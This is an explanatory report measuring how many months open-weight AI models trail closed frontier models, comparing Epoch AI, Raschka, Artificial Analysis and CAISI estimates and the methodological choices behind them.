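# How far open-weight AI models trail the closed frontier, and whether the lag will last

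## What open-weight models are and what "months behind" means

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run. The best-known chatbots run on closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. For years, the best closed models have been more capable than the best open-weight ones, and open-weight developers have kept reaching the same levels later. People who follow the field usually measure this gap in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda for AI safety, puts it at "only several months".

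### Weights, and what downloading them allows

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text, and software repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to improve the model's output. The finished numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A single weight means almost nothing alone, but together the weights hold whatever the model has learned.

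An open-weight model is physically a file of numbers, called weights. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is a little over half a byte per weight, and it all fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Running such a file is harder than storing it, because the computer has to keep the weights in fast memory. Even so, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion weights running on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model uses only 42 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, which keeps the speed tolerable. Users without such machines can rent the model from any of several hosting companies, each running its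 own copy.

Whoever has the file can also change it. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of chosen examples, can adapt a model to a hospital's paperwork or a firm's programming habits. It can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them.

A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet, often through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Most open-weight developers also sell API access, sometimes before they release the weights, so having an API does not make a model closed. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Moonshot put the model on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model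 weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November. The model was closed until its weights came out, so that is the date that counts when measuring the lag.

The difference matters because it determines who can limit what a model does. A company that runs a closed model can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, keep the model from using certain tools, or withdraw it. Nobody can do this for weights that other people have downloaded, because whoever runs the weights decides how to use them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, warns that users can get around built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or with cleverly worded prompts. A closed developer's limits on a dangerous capability therefore hold for everyone only until an open-weight model offers the same capability, and the lag is the length of that period.

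The same lack of central control is also a large part of why people want open weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four kinds of benefit: outsiders can inspect the model, academic and safety researchers can work on it, more people can build with it, and power over AI spreads beyond a few countries and companies. The Singapore Consensus says that closed release of some models might concentrate a great deal of power. A short lag therefore has both advantages and disadvantages.

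### Open weights and open source

News reports often call these models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code, and anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute it. A model's weights are closer to a finished program than to its source code. People can run them and alter them by fine-tuning, but would need the training data and training code to build the model again. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard by a researcher who builds such models, defines open-weight models as those whose trained weights anyone can download and run, and open-source models as those that also come with their training data and code.

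Few models meet the stricter standard. Lambert's examples come mostly from non-profit and research groups, such as Ai2's OLMo models and EleutherAI's Pythia models. The chip company Nvidia falls in between, publishing much but not all of its Nemotron training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that has long defined the term for software. None provided the information about training data that the definition requires. That requirement is fairly lenient. IBM's *What is open-source AI?* explains that developers may leave out data they cannot share, such as personal information, if they describe it in detail.

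Open-weight models also differ in their licences. DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits nearly everything, including resale. Other developers write their own terms. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open both require companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, though he notes that courts have not yet tested many such terms. A licence may deter a large company with lawyers, but it won't stop someone who is willing to break it, so the relevant question for safety is whether the weights are available at all.

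### The main developers

Five companies stand out among the developers of open-weight models, four of them Chinese:

- **Meta** (United States) published the first Llama weights in 2023, kept its first Muse model closed in April 2026, as The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported, and released Muse Spark Open in October.
- **Alibaba** (China) makes the Qwen family, which includes many small open-weight models and some large closed ones.
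- **DeepSeek** (China) became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.
- **Moonshot AI** (China) makes Kimi, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model at the start of December 2026 in a comparison by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*
- **Z.ai** (China), also known as Zhipu, makes GLM, whose version 5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, in the judgement of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

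Three American companies lead among closed models:

- **OpenAI** makes GPT, and in August 2025 also released a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss.
- **Anthropic** makes Claude, and its Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in Raschka's December comparison.
- **Google** makes Gemini, and publishes the weights of a smaller family, Gemma.

Since several of these companies do both, the lag is a comparison between models and not between companies or countries.

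### Benchmarks and indices

We need a measure of capability to tell whether one model has caught up with another. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tasks may be mathematics problems, bugs to fix in real software, or questions about photographs. A model's score is typically the percentage it gets right.

One benchmark is a poor basis for a general comparison, because models are better at some tasks than others. In Mozilla's figures, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On FrontierSWE, which tests repairs to real software, it scored 81.2 against 86.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Someone who saw only the Terminal-Bench scores would conclude that open models had caught up.

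Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the relation between capability and score as an S-shaped curve. A model that is far too weak for a benchmark scores near the bottom, and improvements hardly show. The score climbs quickly when the model's capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, then flattens out near 100%. The benchmark is then saturated, which means that it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. A benchmark can approach this point quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that scores on Epoch's own test of furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

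An index deals with both problems by combining many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Averaging the scores would not work, because no model has been tested on every benchmark, and an old model that did well on easy benchmarks would look better than a new one that did badly on hard ones. The index instead uses item response theory, a technique from school examinations, to estimate the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together. Models that do well on the hard benchmarks get a high ECI. Suppose a 2023 model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a 2026 model only on a hard one. If some models from the years between were tested on both, their results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts the 2023 and 2026 models on the same scale.

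The resulting number has no natural unit. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores about 158, so a gap of eight points is roughly the difference between those two models. Epoch says it is an oversimplification to assume that one number can capture capability. A model with the same ECI as GPT-5 may be clearly better at programming and worse at something else.

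### The lag and the score gap

Imagine a graph with the date along the bottom and index points up the side. One line shows the best score that any closed model has reached so far. It stays flat until a company releases a better model, and then it jumps, so it looks like a staircase. This upper line is also the frontier, the highest capability of any publicly available model on a given date. (Companies may have stronger models that they have not released, which the line leaves out.) A second staircase, lower down, shows the best open-weight score. With invented numbers, the two lines might run like this:

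| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 100 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 130 |
| Best open-weight model | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The score gap is the vertical distance between the lines. In July the best closed model has 130 points and the best open-weight model has 110, so the gap is 20 points. The lag is the horizontal distance, which is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The new open-weight model reaches 110 points in July, and a closed model reached that score in March, so the lag is four months.

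Now suppose progress doubles in speed, so that the closed line rises ten points every month instead of every two, while the open line stays 20 points below it. The closed line now needs only two months to climb 20 points, so the lag falls from four months to two even though the score gap has not changed. As a rule of thumb, the lag is the score gap divided by the number of points per month that the closed line has been gaining. If open-weight developers instead stay four months behind while progress doubles in speed, the score gap grows from 20 points to 40. Two commentators could then disagree about whether open models are falling further behind and both be right, because one is measuring the gap in points and the other in months.

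Measuring the lag in months makes it comparable across indices that use different scales. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs two indices. On one, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October 2026, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. On the other, in December, Kimi scored 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Without knowing the scales, nobody could say whether the gap of three points or the gap of 31 is larger.

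But a small difference in score can change the lag a lot, because the best closed score rises in steps. Suppose the open-weight model released in July had scored 111 instead of 110. The first closed model to match it would then be May's, at 120, rather than March's, at 110, and the lag would be two months instead of four. The lag of any one model is therefore a rough figure, and an average over many models or many days is safer.

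The other difficulty is deciding when to stop counting. The lag as defined above ends on the day the open-weight model comes out. Some trackers keep counting until a better open-weight model replaces it, so the figure grows by a day every day. Raschka gives both numbers for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although the model had not changed.

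Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from about two months to as much as ten. The low figure is Raschka's, for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release. The high figure comes from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and is for the hacking ability of some earlier open-weight models.

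## Calculating the lag from published scores

Two analysts who agree on every model's score and release date can still report lags that differ by months, because they may disagree on when an open-weight model counts as having caught up, which days to count and how to average them. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated lag ranges from zero to 16 months depending on these choices.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day average

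The best-documented estimate comes from Epoch AI, where Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag on the ECI for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those already released.
2. Go back through the history of the frontier and find the last day on which the best model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
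3. Count the days since then.

The published lag is the average of the 148 daily results.

The answer depends heavily on what "significantly" means, and that depends on how the index works. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D. Each benchmark also has a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

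1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the published results. The fit Epoch AI uses makes no assumption about how capability grows over time, so a model gets no credit for being new.

A different batch of test results would have produced somewhat different scores. To estimate how different, Epoch uses a method called the bootstrap. Epoch draws a new set of results at random from the real ones, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others drop out. It then refits the whole index to the new set, and repeats this many times. Each refit gives every model a slightly different score. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.60, with a bootstrap interval from 148.44 to 159.28.

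The interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45, runs from 150.79 to 161.36 and overlaps with most of Kimi's. The two models' scores tend to move together, because a refit that stretches the top of the scale raises both, so the overlap alone doesn't show whether Kimi has caught up. Epoch AI therefore compares the two models within each refit and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of refits.

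Suppose Kimi K2.6 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.19, in 60 refits out of 1,000. GPT-5.2 Pro was the frontier model until 4 February 2026, so Kimi's lag at its release on 20 April would be 75 days. Based on the scores alone, the closed frontier passed Kimi's level in November 2025, and the lag is five months.

With the 5% rule, the average lag was four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average rose to six months for the same models and scores.

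Comparing scores alone suggests more precision than the index has. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.22 and OpenAI's o3-pro 148.13, and that 0.09-point difference shortens Kimi's calculated lag by 58 days. But the 5% rule favors open-weight models, because failing to show that one model is better does not show that the two are equal. Differences are hardest to show when a model has few test results, so a thinly tested open-weight model will seem to catch up sooner than a well-tested one of the same ability.

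Epoch also reports an average score gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Readers can check this figure against Epoch's table of scores:

| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Score gap | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19) | 7.73 | 26 |
| 27 January–4 February | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19) | 5.97 | 9 |
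| 5–18 February | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5.3 Codex (155.89) | 7.67 | 14 |
| 19 February–4 March | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.63) | 8.41 | 14 |
| 5 March–19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) | 9.51 | 46 |
| 20–22 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) | 6.13 | 3 |
| 23 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.35) | 7.75 | 36 |

Weighted by days, the gap averages 8.2 points. (Epoch's table has no entry for whether Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April with a score of 149.94, is open-weight. Counting it as open-weight lowers the average to 8.1.)

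A four-month lag seems too short for an eight-point gap. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. At that pace, an eight-point gap should mean a lag of seven or eight months. The four-month figure is lower because the 5% rule shortens the lag without changing the score gap. Six months is therefore a better central estimate for early 2026 on this index, and four months is a low one.

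Eight points can also be converted into the length of task a model can handle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's measure when the ECI launched, so eight points would be about a threefold difference. Mozilla fitted METR's data directly and found a smaller difference. In its fit, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and open-weight models trail by 4.4 months, so closed models would handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. The two ratios differ so much that each is at best a rough guide.

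### Epoch's earlier estimates

Epoch AI's previous estimate, published in October 2025, was a lag of three months (3.5 before rounding) for January 2023 to October 2025. The 90% interval was wide, from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the score gap averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The old and new figures are averages of different things, so they don't establish that the lag grew from three months to four, although in 2026 Epoch AI described the new gap as slightly larger than the old one.

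Epoch averaged the lag over days in May 2026, but over levels of capability in October 2025. The earlier calculation measured how much later the open line reached each score that both lines had reached, so a long period without progress counted for no more than a short one. It also left out the levels that no open-weight model had yet reached, where the lag was still growing. Both differences tend to make the older figure lower. However, Epoch had too few results to score some recent open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the gap at the time probably looked larger than it was. With an interval as wide as 1.1 to 5.3 months, the rise to four months is weak evidence of any change.

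A year before that, Epoch had found a much longer lag, in a study that TIME reported on in 2024. The study's lead researcher, Ben Cottier, said that the best open model matched closed models "with a lag of about one year". The article's example was Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months later. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch rated the same Llama model as level with the best closed model of its day.

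### Counting back from a release

Raschka's method is simpler. He takes the day on which an open-weight model's weights became public, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high, and subtracts. There is no test of significance and no averaging. The results for five well-known releases were:

- Llama 3.1 405B: 71 days
- DeepSeek-R1: 130 days
- Kimi K3: 95 days
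- Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days
- Amazon Ergo: 175 days

Four of the five are flagships from the main open-weight developers. The fifth, Ergo, is an Amazon model released on 1 December 2026. It scored 323, below the 337 that Kimi K3.1 Pro had already reached. Ergo's 175 days are the lag of the best American open-weight model. Kimi's figure is a better measure of the lag for open-weight models in general.

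Raschka took the scores from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October to track models over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate, so it belongs to the same family as the ECI. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable because its tests change from version to version. When Artificial Analysis replaced several of those tests on the day it launched the Progress Index, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12. Comparing the last score on the old version with the first on the new one would wrongly suggest that open-weight models had suddenly fallen much further behind.

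Applying one version of an index to all dates avoids that problem but creates another. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) used the same subtraction as Raschka on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. The analysis counted only the 23 of 324 open-weight models that had set a new record when they came out. Their lag ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind.

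The 9.8-month figure is suspect because version 4.1 consists of tests that are hard for 2026 models, so older models all score near the bottom, where small differences mean little. Solar Mini, a small model from early 2024, scored higher than several much stronger ones, and yaroslavvb had to remove it by hand. On that index, DeepSeek-V3 was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. On the ECI, which includes easier benchmarks, it beats Claude 3 Opus by six points, and the first closed model to match it is OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024. The same rule then gives a lag of 105 days, or three and a half months. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* handles this problem by dividing the history into eras and comparing each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered then.

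### Four answers for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. Raschka's figure for the lag is also 71 days, so GPT-4o must be the first closed model that scored at least as high as Llama on the Progress Index.

The October 2025 edition of the ECI gives the same date, with GPT-4o at 128.42 and Llama just below at 128.05. In the May 2026 edition, after Epoch had added new results and refitted the index, Llama is at 129.05 and GPT-4o at 128.91. The first closed model at or above Llama is now Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, which shortens the lag to 33 days. In a later edition, shown on Epoch AI's page *Llama 3.1-405B*, both Llama and GPT-4o round to 128.

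Refits can change other models' scores by more. Both editions put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, but all other scores can change. The score for Moonshot's original Kimi K2, released in July 2025, rose from 134.84 to 140.60, which cuts its lag at release from ten months to under seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best closed model in July 2024, but its lead over Llama was too small to be statistically significant. Epoch AI found that, counting only significant differences, open-weight models had caught up and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

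Llama 3.1 405B, released 16 months after GPT-4, was the first open-weight model to beat GPT-4's score of 125.96 in the May 2026 table. With the significance test, DeepSeek-V2 had caught up two months earlier, with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126. The closed frontier gained only three points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a small difference in the score at which we measure the lag changes the answer by more than a year.

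The 71 days is the age of the closed model that Llama most resembled, while the 16 months is how long GPT-4's level of capability was available only from companies that controlled access to it. Newspapers usually quote the first kind of figure, but estimating how long a closed developer's safeguards will hold requires the second.

### Kimi K2.6, Qwen and the ECI table

The table of ECI scores is public, so anyone can do this calculation for a new model. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60. The obvious models to compare it with are GPT-5 (150.00, 7 August 2025), which scored lower, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.45, 18 November 2025), which scored higher.

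We then check whether any other closed model falls between them. GPT-5 Pro does, with a score of 150.21 and a release date of 7 October 2025. GPT-5.1 came out on 13 November but scores only 149.71, so it never set a record. Gemini 3 Flash scores 150.94, but it came out in December, after Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Kimi's level. The last frontier model that Kimi K2.6 beat is therefore GPT-5 Pro, released 195 days before Kimi, and the first closed model at or above Kimi's score is Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days before Kimi.

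Here is the same calculation for four open-weight models, all on the May 2026 edition of the index:

| Open-weight model | ECI | Last frontier model it beat | Days | First closed model at or above it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 129.05 | GPT-4o (128.91) | 71 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00) | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.86 | o1-mini (136.68) | 130 | o1 (142.83) | 34 |
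| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 145.81 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version (145.07) | 122 | o3 (147.27) | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 151.60 | GPT-5 Pro (150.21) | 195 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 153 |

Each open-weight model scored between two closed ones, so the two counts give a lower and an upper estimate of its lag. Kimi K2.6 scored above GPT-5 Pro and below Gemini 3 Pro, which puts its lag at roughly five to six and a half months. The range is narrow for Alibaba's Qwen model, from 100 to 122 days, but wide for DeepSeek-R1 because OpenAI's o1 was a large improvement over o1-mini.

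Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1's lag at 130 days, compared with 34 in the table, although both figures use the same rule. On the Progress Index, one of the two models that OpenAI released in September 2024 was as good as R1. On the ECI, R1 beats both, and only the full o1, released in December, is better. R1's scores on the two indices differ by a few points at most, but this changes the lag by 96 days because the difference coincides with a jump in the closed frontier.

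The lag can also be counted from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, since GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.21 points higher and the two are practically equal in capability. Going by scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5, 256 days (more than eight months) after GPT-5's release. Two weeks earlier, GLM-5.1 had come within 0.06 points of GPT-5.

### How the lag grows between releases

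All the figures in the table are for the day of release, when an open-weight model's lag is shortest. The lag then grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 within a month.

Over a longer period, the lag repeatedly climbs and then drops sharply. When Alibaba released its Qwen model in July 2025, the lag on the ECI was 100 days. No open-weight model beat Qwen's score for four months. DeepSeek-V3.2 did on 1 December, with 146.46, but it still scored below o3, which had come out in April, so the lag was still counted from o3's release and did not fall. By 26 January 2026, open-weight models were 285 days behind. Kimi K2.5 came out the next day and reduced the lag to 173 days. It rose again to 255 days before Kimi K2.6 cut it to 153.

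The calculated lag depends on the date, and was just over three months in July 2025 but more than nine in January 2026. From the Qwen release to the end of Epoch's window on 28 May 2026, the daily lag averages 196 days, while the lag at release averages 164 days across the four record-setting models. A model's average lag over its time as the best open-weight model is its lag at release plus half of that time. If no better open-weight model appears for 120 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, its lag of 64 days at release will become an average of about 124.

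Unlike the lag, the score gap changes only when somebody releases a better model, and closed releases widen it. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026, the gap jumped from 6.13 points to 7.75, while the lag went from 155 days to 156. A powerful new closed model is therefore no evidence that the lag in months has grown, but it does mean that the next open-weight model needs a larger gain in score to catch up. Mozilla found a gap of only five ECI points on 1 September 2026, compared with Epoch's average of eight, and says that the gap resets with every release cycle. A gap measured on a single day is hard to interpret without knowing where in the cycle that day fell.

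### What to ask of a "months behind" figure

- Which open-weight models does it cover? The best one in the world, the best American one and an average of several releases can be months apart.
- Which index does it use, and which edition? Scores from different editions do not belong in the same calculation, even for the same model.
- What counts as catching up? The open-weight model may have to beat a closed model, match it, or merely not be significantly worse.
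- When does the count stop? A lag at release is almost always shorter than a lag today or an average over all days.
- Which release dates does it use? OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, and counting from the announcement more than doubles the Qwen model's lag, from 100 days to 217. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model before its weights were out.
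- Could developers have trained on the tests? *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, against 4 to 6 on public ones, and CAISI's estimate is also about eight months.

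## Correcting the figure for trained-on tests, poor serving and unreleased models

DeepSeek's own test results put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about two months behind the closed frontier, and yaroslavvb's figure is almost the same. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put it about eight months behind. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

### How training on the tests shortens the lag

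Most benchmarks' questions are public, and many of the answers are too. When developers collect text from the internet for training, they pick up this material, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination, and it can be unintentional.

A developer can also train towards a test on purpose. Much of the recent progress in language models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a practice environment and software rewards the attempts that succeed. SemiAnalysis points out that a company that wants a better score on a public benchmark can build environments that closely mimic its tasks. The model may never see the real questions. It does get better at tasks of that type, but its score rises by more than its general ability. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in these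 environments, where the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new ones and the companies that follow them, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

Training towards the tests affects the measured lag only if open-weight developers do more of it than closed developers. If it adds two points to every model's score, the lag stays the same, but if it adds them only to open-weight models' scores, the lag shrinks by about two months, because the closed frontier has been gaining roughly a point a month on the ECI.

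Lambert presumes the Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks, since they want people to see them as always close behind the best closed models. But he thinks it would be naive to explain their results by that alone. He finds their models strong in use but less robust, for example with long inputs.

Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found that the list included many tests of vision and of work with software tools, but none of long documents or hacking, and no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

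The choice of index had a similar effect. scaling01 compared K3 with the closed models just above and below it. The estimated lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where tool use and short programming tasks make up 58% of the weight, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Another blogger, thezvi, also expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was six months behind.

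### Public and private benchmarks compared

If developers cannot see a test's questions, they cannot train on them. Ihle (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 8 to 10 months on 8 private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on 9 public ones.

The method sets a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measures the time from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to cross several thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to cross some of these, on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those thresholds was 4.3 months. The analysis uses about 110 such measurements.

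Each reading is assigned to the date on which its clock stopped, so the measure gives the age of the gaps that open-weight models are closing now. Nobody can yet measure how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, because those clocks are still running. Dating each reading to the start of its clock would create a false trend. The only readings for recent months would come from clocks that stopped quickly, so the lag would appear to be shrinking.

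One open-weight release can match several earlier closed-model scores at once, including some set long before. Kimi K2.5 matched one about ten months after it was set, though its own score put it less far behind than that. The resulting lags are therefore closer to an average over days than to a lag at release. They are comparable with the averages of four and six months from Epoch AI's data, which match the range for public benchmarks, but not with Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

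The two groups share no benchmarks, but in both, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. A single odd benchmark is therefore unlikely to have produced the trend.

The difference between the groups is harder to interpret because they differ in more than secrecy. All three benchmarks that the analysis classes as reasoning tests are private, and reasoning is the category with the longest lag. Open-weight models may be worse at reasoning, or their developers may have had no chance to train on those three tests, and these data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Developers also reported many of the older public scores themselves.

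### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 Pro and three closed models on nine benchmarks. Two were held out, meaning that DeepSeek should not have been able to train on their questions. One is PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

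| Benchmark | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
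| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6, which was then roughly two months old. CAISI's scores on the last six benchmarks in the table are consistent with this. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of them and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond and five behind on SWE-Bench Verified. But on the first three benchmarks, it was 14 to 17 points behind.

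To combine the results, CAISI uses a simpler version of the formula behind the ECI. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Unlike the ECI's formula, this one has no slope, and δ describes a single task and not a whole benchmark.

The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI scales the scores so that every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, each with a margin of 28. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 times 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's.

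Easy benchmarks hide most of the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 and V4 Pro's are 1/12.5, or 0.08, which is a probability of about 7%. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed 42% of the time. On one that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed 89% of the time.

The ratio of 12.5 applies to single tasks. Benchmarks also include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, and these bring the overall scores closer together. On PortBench, scores of 78% and 44% give an odds ratio of only about 4.5.

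V4 Pro was similar in overall capability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI's trend lines for the best American and Chinese models were also roughly eight months apart.

### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the answer. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI may therefore have had a reason to pick tests that would make V4 Pro look bad. One of its charts shows only the benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, but the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite, which CAISI says it committed to in advance.

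CAISI's weighting is more open to criticism. It gives equal weight to five areas: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Three of the nine benchmarks share the weight for mathematics, while hacking has only CTF-Archive-Diamond and abstract reasoning has only ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro did badly on those two and one other, and the three together carry half the total weight. Counting all nine equally would probably shorten the estimated lag, but it would give more weight to the mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, which are close to saturated and so add little information.

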